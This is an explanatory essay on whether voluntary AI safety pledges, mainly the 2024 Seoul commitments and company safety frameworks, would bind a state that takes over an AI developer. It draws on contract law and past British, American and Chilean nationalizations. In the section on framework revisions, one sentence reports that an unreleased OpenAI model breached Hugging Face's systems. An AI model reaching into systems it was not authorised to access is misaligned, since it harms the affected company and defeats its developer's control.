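# Whether corporate AI safety pledges bind a state that takes over the company

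## What the companies signed in Seoul and how a state can take one over

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary promises by developers of advanced AI. The governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, as an AI summit opened in Seoul. Sixteen organisations agreed to them at the time, and four more joined in February 2025. The signatories promised to test their most capable models for severe risks, to state in advance what level of risk they would find intolerable, and to publish a safety framework explaining how they would stay below that level. They also promised not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

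Most of the signatories are private companies, and the commitments mainly give governments an outside role, advising and receiving information. In the summer of 2026, the US president, a US senator and, according to press reports, one of the signatories raised the idea of public ownership in American AI companies. A government that gained control of such a company would get its models, computers and staff, but it is much less clear that the government would also take on the company's commitments, or that anyone could enforce them.

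### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul summit followed the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In the UK government's Seoul press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, ministers presented the new commitments as an extension of what companies had agreed at Bletchley, with more signatories, now including some from China and the United Arab Emirates. The commitments' official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records further organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

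| Home country at signing | Signatories of May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Nvidia, Magic |
| China | Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

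The country where a company has its headquarters matters because the commitments treat that country's government as the company's "home government". Eleven of the twenty signatories have their headquarters in the United States, so a single act of Congress could apply to more than half of them.

The text is short. The copy in the policy archive AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has a preamble, three "outcomes", eight numbered undertakings and a few definitions. It covers only a signatory's "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence.

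| Outcome | No. | What the organisation undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Organisations identify, assess and manage risks | I | Assess the risks of a model across its life cycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. |
| | II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and check whether a model has crossed them. |
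| | III | Explain how mitigations will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased models. |
| | IV | Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Continue only if the remaining risk stays below it; otherwise do not develop or deploy the model at all. |
| | V | Keep investing in the ability to do all this, and take account of new science and international standards. |
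| 2. Organisations are accountable | VI | Adhere to I–V, with internal governance, assigned responsibilities and enough resources. |
| 3. Organisations are transparent to outsiders | VII | Publish how they implement I–VI, unless publication would add disproportionate risk or expose sensitive commercial information. Share the fuller detail with trusted actors such as home governments. |
| | VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in judging the risks, the framework and the organisation's adherence to it. |

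Undertaking IV is the strongest promise and the one that a state in a hurry to have a particular model would have most reason to set aside. The preamble to the eight undertakings adds a looser affirmation of "current best practices". The signatories say they will have staff and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, work toward sharing information, guard against theft by insiders, reward people who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and report publicly what their systems can and cannot do.

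The companies describe all of this as "voluntary commitments". In a statement that the UK government published that day, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, saw the commitments as groundwork for domestic regulation. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches to the three outcomes, which "may evolve in the future", but said they would publish any change and their reasons for it. The text has no clause on a sale, a merger or a change of control, and no penalty for a signatory that breaks its commitments.

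### What a safety framework contains

The preamble asked each signatory to show how it had met the commitments by publishing a safety framework before the summit in France. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had already introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy of this kind appeared that September. By December 2025, the date of METR's comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework.

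A typical framework starts from a threat model, a plausible route by which an AI system could contribute to catastrophe. The most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For each, the developer sets a capability threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, had one for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then runs evaluations, tests meant to bring out the most a model can do, and compares the results with the threshold. If the model comes close, the framework calls for safeguards that limit what users can get the model to do and that protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

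Finally, the companies set conditions for stopping. OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. Meta's policy is to stop development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk.

The frameworks differ considerably on this point. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development, but all twelve have a procedure for updating the policy. Revisions are common. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026.

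A signatory's pledge consists of its Seoul commitments and the safety framework it publishes under them. The commitments are the same for every signatory and have no expiry date. Each company has its own framework, which contains most of the detail, and whoever runs the company can amend it. After a state takeover, the government's appointees could therefore weaken the framework through its own amendment procedure without openly repudiating it.

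### Four ways to take over a company

A takeover is any act by which a state gains control of a developer. Nationalization is a takeover in which the state acquires ownership, usually under a statute. No state has yet nationalized a large private AI laboratory, so the examples come from banks, railways and telephone companies.

The least disruptive method is to buy shares. During the 2008 financial crisis, the British government put capital into the Royal Bank of Scotland and became its majority shareholder. The bank remained the same company. It kept its name, board structure and stock exchange listing, and still owed its customers and creditors what it had owed them before. The government sold its last shares in 2025. A state can also take shares by order, without the owners' consent, as the British Treasury did with another bank, Northern Rock, earlier in 2008.

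A legislature can instead transfer a company's business without taking over the company itself. The Transport Act 1947 transferred the undertakings of Britain's main-line railway companies to the British Transport Commission, a new public corporation, on 1 January 1948. Lawyers call this vesting. The statute itself transfers the property, rights and liabilities, so nobody has to sign a transfer for each contract or asset. What the new holder owes depends on the act's wording. A public corporation of this type is publicly owned but is a separate legal person from the government, with its own assets and debts.

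A state can also run a company temporarily, which changes less on paper but possibly more in practice. In December 1917, with the United States at war and its rail network jammed, President Woodrow Wilson took possession of the country's railroads, and a federal Railroad Administration ran them until March 1920. The private companies kept their title and received compensation but did not decide which trains ran. When President Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, however, the Supreme Court held within two months that he had no power to do so without authority from Congress.

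A state takes over a company most completely when it converts it into a government department. On 1 January 1912 the British Post Office, then a department under a minister, took over the network and staff of the National Telephone Company. From then on the people who ran most of Britain's telephones worked for the Crown. The minister was responsible for the exchanges directly rather than through a separate company, and a subscriber with a grievance had a dispute with the government.

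Each of the four methods would leave a different party in charge of an AI developer's pledge. After a share purchase, the company that agreed to the Seoul commitments would still exist and could still keep them, though its new majority shareholder could replace the directors. After a statutory transfer, the models and researchers would move to a public corporation that had never agreed to the commitments. Under temporary operation, the signatory would still be the owner, but it could not honour undertaking IV because someone else would decide what to train and release. If a laboratory became part of a defence or energy ministry, only the state could keep the pledge.

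A government can influence a developer without taking it over, through regulation, contracts or a minority stake. Regulation limits what a company may do but leaves its management in charge. In July 2026, for instance, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, Axios reported in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). That gave the government a great deal of power over one decision, but OpenAI's own management still ran the company and answered for its framework. Under a contract, the state is a customer that can insist on terms or take its business elsewhere. A minority stake gives it a share of the profits and some votes.

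The US government already holds stakes of this last kind. According to Axios, it took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that the administration had also taken a stake in IBM, a Seoul signatory. Neither holding is a takeover as long as other shareholders can outvote the government. The percentage is only a rough guide to control, because a small holding with a veto can give more control over a release decision than a large one without votes. A government that also regulates the company may not need to use its votes.

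### The American proposals of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump told reporters that the government might take equity in AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all signatories, as possible targets. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," Trump said. He talked about giving "pieces" of the industry to the American public and announced meetings with the companies, but gave no percentage. According to Stan, no legal mechanism existed for such a scheme.

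Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, had called for a public stake a few days earlier and released a bill on 18 June. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in stock, which would put half of each company into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The fund could not sell the shares. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, adds that a seven-member commission would vote the shares to block decisions that harm the public. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

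A shareholder with half of the votes can defeat any resolution that needs a majority, and can usually choose the board too if the other half is spread among many investors. The Sanders bill would therefore be a takeover in substance. It would also require companies with both AI and other businesses to separate the two, so that the public's share is in the AI business alone. Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to the Seoul commitments as whole companies, so if Congress split them, it would be unclear whether the pledge stayed with the parent or went with the laboratory. Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

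The third proposal came from the industry itself. At the start of July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same proportion to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued OpenAI's contribution at about $42.6 billion. Axios described the conversations as very preliminary, noted that a deal would probably need an act of Congress, and quoted investors who saw the offer as a public relations move. With 5%, the government would be a minority shareholder and OpenAI would remain in charge of its own pledge.

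Public ownership could as easily strengthen a safety pledge as weaken it, depending on what the owner wanted from the company. Sanders wants public shareholders who can "stand up and say no" to harmful developments, which is similar in spirit to undertaking IV and would reinforce it. Axios, by contrast, pointed out that a government with money in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

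As far as public reporting up to early December 2026 shows, no government has taken over a Seoul signatory since the summit, and the talks about stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have produced no announced deal. TII was already an Abu Dhabi government institute when it signed. Calls for a takeover continue. In early November the journalist Spencer Ackerman repeated a call to expropriate the AI companies outright, stressing in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that this did not mean rescuing their owners.

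### What "bind" could mean

To ask whether a pledge would bind a state after a takeover is to ask several questions at once, and the answer to one does not settle the next. A promise might survive the change of owner and still have nobody able to enforce it. A government might equally be free of any legal duty and keep the promise anyway. In order, the questions are these:

1. Did the pledge oblige the company to do anything before the takeover?
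2. If it did, does the obligation pass to the new owner or public body, or can the law that carries out the takeover end it?
3. Will a court hold a government to a promise that it inherited and did not make?
4. Does the company's agreement to the Seoul commitments become the state's own under international law?
5. Could a state bind itself to the pledge by a public declaration?
6. Who could enforce the pledge once the developer is part of the government, or the government owns it?
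7. Can the Seoul commitments still work as written when the developer takes its orders from the home government that was supposed to advise it from outside?
8. Whatever the law requires, would a government keep the pledge, replace it or drop it, judging by earlier companies that passed into state ownership and by the signatories that already have ties to a state?

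## How far the pledge binds the company before a takeover

A government that takes over an AI developer can inherit only the obligations the developer already had. If the company could have dropped its pledge the day before the takeover without owing anyone anything, the government inherits no obligation from that pledge.

Private law has three main ways to make a promise enforceable. A contract binds the parties because each gives something for the other's promise. Promissory estoppel protects a person who reasonably relied on a promise, and a deed binds its maker because of its form. The Seoul text names no governing law, and the rules vary from country to country. English and American law are the obvious places to start, because the UK government co-announced the commitments and most of the signatories are based in the United States.

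### Contract

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance, consideration (something of value that each side gives the other) and an intention to be legally bound. Its terms must also be definite enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken them.

The first difficulty in treating the pledge as a contract is identifying the other party. In AGORA's copy, the companies "undertake" to develop AI responsibly "in furtherance of safe and trustworthy AI", but they do not say to whom. The British and Korean governments announced the list of names but gave the companies nothing in return, such as money, a licence or a promise to hold off regulating, so a contract with either government fails for lack of consideration.

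A company can also make an offer to the whole world. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892), the maker of a supposed influenza remedy had advertised £100 to anyone who used it as directed and still fell ill. The English Court of Appeal made the company pay a Mrs Carlill, who had accepted the offer by using the remedy as directed and had then fallen ill. The Seoul text contains no request for the public to do anything, so a member of the public has no way to accept.

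The other signatories are better candidates to enforce the pledge. In *Clarke v Dunraven*, a case from the 1890s, one yacht sank another at a regatta. The House of Lords held that the two owners had a contract with each other, although each had only written to the yacht club agreeing to its rules. Sixteen companies that agree to the same eight undertakings on the same day are in a somewhat similar position. Each company's promise in undertaking IV to hold back a dangerous model could be consideration for the others' promises, since a developer that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. On this view, Anthropic could sue Meta for breaking that undertaking.

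The argument probably fails because a contract requires an intention to be legally bound. English courts presume that businesses mean their agreements to be binding, but clear wording can displace the presumption, and the companies called these commitments voluntary. In *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining Corporation* (1989), a bank had lent money to a subsidiary after the parent company wrote that its policy was to ensure that the subsidiary could always meet its liabilities. The subsidiary collapsed, the parent refused to pay, and the Court of Appeal held that the parent had stated its policy at the time without promising to keep it. A judge could read a safety framework the same way, since it is also a statement of policy. The argument may not do much better in other countries. French law, which would matter for Mistral, does not require consideration, but it does require an agreement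 meant to create obligations.

### Reliance and deeds

Promissory estoppel can make a promise enforceable without consideration. In the version that most American courts follow, a judge can enforce a promise if the promisor should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and only enforcement would avoid injustice. Courts in California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, also require the promise to be clear and unambiguous. English law generally lets a person use promissory estoppel to defend against a claim but not to bring one.

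The British government might say that it relied on the pledge by putting off legislation. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the responsible ministry answered questions about mandatory rules, and whether voluntary ones were enough, by saying that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". But a government that can legislate at any time would struggle to show a loss. It would also have to show that its reliance was reasonable, even though Computer Weekly, citing Politico, reported that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley Park to open their systems to testing before release had still not done so by late April 2024, a few weeks before Seoul.

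A rival signatory that delayed a model at great cost because it believed the others would do the same would have suffered a real loss. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both published what they might do if competitors do not hold back, so neither could easily claim to have relied on competitors' restraint. An employee who gave up a better-paid job to join a laboratory because of its safety framework may have the most concrete case. Even then, a court would be more likely to compensate the employee than to stop the model.

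A deed needs neither consideration nor reliance. Under English law the document must make clear that it is a deed, and its maker must execute it, usually by signing before a witness, and deliver it. A developer could promise by deed, or covenant, with a named charity or public body to follow undertaking IV, and that body could then go to court to enforce the promise. The Seoul commitments are a list of promises and names on a government website, which is not a deed. Many American states, including California, no longer let a formal seal replace consideration, so a developer there would need to find a counterparty and make a contract supported by consideration.

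### The freedom to revise

The preamble says that signatories' approaches to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve", and it describes those approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII". Read literally, this lets signatories change the eight undertakings themselves, as well as the company frameworks that put them into practice. A company could then abandon undertaking IV, publish its reasons and argue that it had stayed within the text. Only the outcomes would remain fixed, and "effectively identify, assess and manage risks" is so general that almost any developer could claim to be doing it.

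Contract lawyers call a promise illusory if whoever made it can withdraw it at will, and such a promise cannot serve as consideration. The duty to publish changes and give reasons keeps the Seoul commitments from being entirely illusory. This duty is also the part of the revision clause that outsiders can check most easily.

Companies have used this freedom in different ways. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The revision also moved persuasion, the danger that a model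 could manipulate people on a large scale, out of the framework and into other company policies. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both changes. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the new version as clearer and better organised, but said it "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps this division. In it, Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit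 to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally, and it describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments.

The difference is clearest at the threshold for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that the industry have a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not steal the model's weights and use them to cause catastrophe. For itself, it lists ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its development work and published risk reports, but does not guarantee that these will be enough. It promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, whereas Undertaking IV has no such conditions. The first is where Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads the field with a model of this kind. The second is where all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it needs time to match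 them.

Anthropic gave its reasons openly, as the Seoul text requires. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Even if these reasons are persuasive, the company that made the promise also decided that circumstances had changed, rewrote the promise and owed nobody compensation.

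Anthropic has also made smaller revisions on its own. In October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy, it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the delay had improved the tests and posed minimal risk, which may well be right. Under an ordinary contract, though, a party that misses a deadline needs the other side's agreement to change it.

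Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again, now that its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. An unreleased OpenAI model had also breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the changes as tightening its standards. A company that is free to revise its framework can strengthen it as well as weaken it, and a framework frozen in 2023 would probably have made a poor safety rule by 2026.

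### How specific the promises are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what the twelve published frameworks commit companies to do. The researchers, at SaferAI, adapted risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria. They scored each framework on every criterion and recorded the quotations and reasoning behind each score.

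The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The researchers calculated that a framework matching the highest score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
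| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies could therefore make firmer promises by copying their competitors, especially about who makes decisions and who checks them. Other gaps are industry-wide. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. It was often unclear who had the final decision. Stelling and colleagues also found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. If so, those companies may have failed to meet even the duty to explain themselves.

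The researchers acknowledge that the standard is demanding, since older industries have had decades to develop their methods. The scores measure what companies have written, and a developer may do more or less than its framework promises. A claimant in court has to prove a breach, so the more damaging finding there is that the vague wording makes it hard to determine whether a company has kept its commitments.

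Better drafting would not solve all of this, because the people who carry out a framework know far more about it than anyone else, including the company's own board, as Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They propose that independent reviewers check whether developers follow their frameworks, and note that Anthropic and G42 had already promised such reviews. Anthropic's current policy provides for a review about once a year, which covers the policy's main procedures but not whether the outcomes were safe.

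The promise to publish a framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 was specific and easy to check. Homewood and colleagues counted twelve companies with a published framework in May 2025, and METR counted the same number in December, which is 60% of the twenty companies that made the pledge. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen companies, and two were among the four that joined in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, names 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, TII and Zhipu AI as having published nothing. METR did not count IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, or Samsung, which had a framework for AI on its own devices.

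A company may publish a safety framework without following it. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated five signatories that had published frameworks. Two had substantially implemented theirs, according to their own survey answers, and a third was still working on it. It was unclear how far the other two had implemented theirs.

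An earlier set of promises has a similar record. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies, ten of them also Seoul signatories, on eight commitments that the White House had obtained from 2023 onwards. They used 30 yes-or-no indicators and relied on what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%, a figure unrelated to SaferAI's. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, but the White House had set up no way to check.

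### The case that the pledge binds

The best evidence on the other side is that companies sometimes act as if their pledges bind them. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached its framework's Critical threshold for cyberattack capability. Axios reported that OpenAI paused two weeks of training for deployment and kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold and therefore required stronger safeguards. Anthropic says its own policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse.

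Companies have also repeatedly and publicly reaffirmed their frameworks to governments that welcomed them. A claimant could argue that, after several years of this, "voluntary" means only that the companies chose to make the commitments, not that they may still abandon them. Courts look at conduct as well as labels, and it is more reasonable to rely on a promise that a company keeps repeating than on a single press release.

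However, the companies have repeated their reservations just as often. OpenAI and Anthropic both call their frameworks living documents, and Anthropic calls its current policy voluntary in the first sentence. A company can follow its own rule for years, even to its real disadvantage, without owing it to anyone. The pauses over Astra are therefore weak evidence of a legal duty, though they are good evidence that a framework can influence the company that wrote it, and a new owner might well find the same staff and procedures still at work.

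Companies have also begun to put their legal duties and voluntary commitments in separate documents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes new laws in California and New York that require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for such requirements and kept its Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. A duty to follow the legal document would not necessarily cover everything in the voluntary one.

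A pledge becomes enforceable most easily when somebody writes it into a contract. A large customer, an investor or a government department could make compliance with the developer's framework a term of its agreement, and could then claim damages or end the agreement if the developer broke that term. To hold the company to fixed commitments, the contract would have to cite a particular dated version of the framework, because a reference to the framework "as amended from time to time" would let the company change them.

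Some existing arrangements come close to this. An Anthropic officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the company's policy, which should prevent conflicting deals but does not by itself give the other party any rights. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, sets out protocols for four outside organisations that examine the company's models and safeguards, including rules on disputes and publication. If these are contractual terms, an assessor could insist on the access or publication rights it had negotiated, but those rights would not allow it to stop a release. If a government took over OpenAI, such agreements would be among the company's ordinary contracts, and the named counterparty to each could object if the new owner ignored it.

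## What nationalization laws do with a company's existing obligations

Even if a pledge is not legally binding, the contracts a developer makes in connection with it can be. A share purchase normally leaves those contracts in force, while a transfer of the business transfers only what the statute specifies. Legislatures have often made exceptions to both rules for particular debts and contracts.

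### Taking the shares

A company is a legal person separate from its shareholders. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), the House of Lords held that a bootmaker who owned all but six of the shares in his company did not owe its debts. American corporate law follows the same principle. The company is the borrower under its loans and the employer of its staff, and it remains so when its shares change hands.

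Parliament relied on this in the Iron and Steel Act 1949, which nationalized most of the British steel industry. In February 1951 the securities of the companies listed in the Act passed to a new public body, the Iron and Steel Corporation of Great Britain. The companies kept their names, works and contracts. A Conservative government reversed the policy in 1953 by dissolving the Corporation and giving the securities to an agency that was to sell them. A shipyard with a long supply contract could have dealt with the same steel company throughout, even as the steel company's ownership changed from private to public and back.

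Many commercial contracts contain a change-of-control clause, which lets one side end the contract if the other gets a new owner. A company that rents computing power to an AI developer might use such a clause after a nationalization, unless the statute prevented it.

A share transfer also leaves the company's constitution in place. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, American companies whose founding documents state a public purpose that directors must weigh against profit. That purpose would survive a takeover, but an owner with enough votes could change it. Promises in a company's constitution can still expose a state to litigation. Argentina faced years of it over the bylaws of the oil company YPF after taking a majority stake in 2012. A safety framework is much less protected than a constitution, because management can usually amend it without a shareholder vote.

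### Moving the business to a new body

The *Coal Industry Nationalisation Act 1946* instead moved the mines to a new National Coal Board and left the colliery companies in existence to receive compensation. Under section 5, the main assets were to "vest in the Board, by virtue of this section and without further assurance", meaning without separate deeds. For other assets, either the Board or the owner could require the transfer, and in some cases an arbitrator decided if the other side objected.

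Section 7 of the Act dealt with contracts. It covered only the kinds listed in a schedule, which were to "have effect in favour of and against the Board" to the extent the schedule laid down. Contracts of any other kind stayed with the old company. If the parties disagreed about whether a contract was of a listed kind, they went to arbitration.

The Board could also refuse some contracts that were on the list. It had twelve months to give notice that a provision was "not reasonably necessary" for the purposes in the schedule, or that the company had agreed to it "with unreasonable want of prudence". The other party could usually go to arbitration, but needed the minister's consent to do so for contracts of personal service. If the notice stood, the Act treated the liability as never having transferred to the Board and released both parties from that provision.

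This power applied only to provisions that a company had agreed or varied on or after 1 August 1945, a few days after Labour, which had promised to nationalize coal, won the general election. From then on, an owner who expected to lose the mine had little reason to bargain hard and might sign a generous contract with a friend at the future Board's expense. A developer that feared nationalization might likewise try to protect its framework by making it a binding contract with a charity. A law modeled on the coal legislation would make that contract one of the easiest to disclaim, because it would be recent and a new board could argue that the business did not need it.

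Assets passed to the Board "free from any charge or lien for securing money or money's worth", so a secured lender lost its claim on the pit itself. Regulations could specify which other restrictions and liabilities would still apply to an asset after the transfer. Parliament could therefore decide who owed a debt separately from whether the property still secured it.

The Transport Act 1947 was more generous to people with claims on the old companies. Its long title, in vLex's copy of the *Transport Act 1947*, provides for the transfer of "undertakings, parts of undertakings, property, rights, obligations and liabilities" to the British Transport Commission. Many of the railways' duties came from the special legislation under which they had grown up. According to an explanation of clause 14 in Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*HC Deb 30 April 1947*), the general aim was to give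 the Commission all the rights and obligations under "several thousands of private Acts" and a number of public ones.

Even this transfer had exceptions. When the Commission took over certain loans, it did not have to provide the collateral security that the railway companies had promised their lenders. The speaker saw no hardship in this, since the Treasury would guarantee the Commission's stock, making its credit at least as good as the old security. That was probably true, but Parliament, not the lenders, decided that the substitute was good enough. The bill's next clause, listed in Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 30 April 1947*, was headed "Disclaimer of agreements".

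Courts sometimes read broad wording in a transfer law narrowly. In *Nokes v Doncaster Amalgamated Collieries* (1940), a court had used a general power in the Companies Act to transfer one colliery company's property, rights and liabilities to another. The House of Lords held that the order did not transfer a miner's employment contract, because workers were free to choose their employer and Parliament had not clearly removed that freedom. Since those words did not cover an ordinary employment contract, a court would be unlikely to read similar words as covering a policy statement that the company had called voluntary.

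### British Steel, 2025 to 2026

The most recent British example, British Steel, went through two stages. In April 2025 the company belonged to the Chinese firm Jingye, and its blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in the country, were close to shutting down. Parliament passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*, which let a minister direct a steel company in England to use specified assets in a specified way. The government could order raw materials and instruct the company's managers and workforce, as the BBC's *Why did the government take control of British Steel?* explained. Jingye remained the owner and still held all the shares when the National Audit Office published its *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* in March 2026.

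The 2025 Act therefore transferred control but left every obligation with the company. A law firm's note on LexBlog contrasted it with the bank rescue laws of 2008 and 2009, which let the government acquire a bank's securities or assets. An equivalent law for AI could let the government direct a developer to use its computers for a particular training run.

The government then took ownership of British Steel in the summer of 2026. The *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* received royal assent on 15 July. Its long title, on UK Parliament's page for the Act, provides for the transfer of either "securities issued by, or property, rights and liabilities of, a steel undertaking". The government made the *British Steel Limited Property Transfer Regulations 2026* the same day, and they came into force on 16 July, according to UK Parliament's record of them. Their name indicates that ministers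 chose to transfer the property rather than the securities. UK Parliament's list of instruments under the Act also includes a companion instrument that modified other laws for the purpose of the transfer.

Senedd Cymru's *Legislative Consent Memorandum* (2026), written by the Welsh Government, goes through the bill clause by clause as ministers introduced it. Parliament amended the bill before passing it, but the original version shows what a modern government wants from such a law. Under that version, a property transfer would take effect even if a contract forbade it or required someone's consent. The transfer could also be free of any trust, liability or other encumbrance, so ministers could take a steelworks and leave some of its liabilities with the old company.

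Under other clauses, the new holder could count as the same person as the old one, so that agreements, employment and court cases continued without a break. Licences would continue unless the regulations provided otherwise. The regulations could also stop a counterparty from treating the takeover as grounds for ending a contract, even if the contract had a change-of-control clause of the kind described above. For about a week, the government could suspend some of the company's contractual obligations so that the transfer itself did not put the company in breach.

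The bill went further than the 1946 coal law in one respect. It let ministers cancel or modify an arrangement between the steel company and a third party after either a share transfer or a property transfer, subject to a requirement of reasonable consideration. A company's separate legal personality keeps its contracts alive after the shares change hands, but it does not protect them from a statute that gives ministers power to end them. The order that took Northern Rock's shares in 2008 did something similar to a promise the bank had made to a charity.

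MPs worried more about which obligations the state would take on than about which it might not. An opposition amendment recorded in Hansard's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* would have required, before any transfer, a statement on contingent liabilities, which are sums the state might have to pay if some later event occurred. The Commons rejected it, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* (2026). After the takeover, a minister told the House that an independent valuer would decide what Jingye should receive and that the amount "could be nil", as Hansard's *British Steel* (2026) records. A Liberal Democrat MP said in the same exchange that the valuation would take environmental liabilities into account. Liabilities get this much attention in a nationalization because they can be priced, and it is hard to see how a valuer would price a promise not to release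 a dangerous model.

### Chile's test of useful investment

On 16 July 1971 Chile amended its constitution to nationalize the large copper mines, whose main foreign investors were the American companies Kennecott and Anaconda. The amendment, which Congress had approved unanimously, is best known for letting President Salvador Allende deduct past "excess profits" from the companies' compensation. For the largest mines, the deductions left nothing to pay.

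The amendment also made the state responsible for the mines' loans only if the money had been usefully invested, and the president decided whether it had been. A lender that had done everything it promised could still lose its claim because of how the borrower had spent the money. Ordinarily, a bank can collect from a company that wasted its loan.

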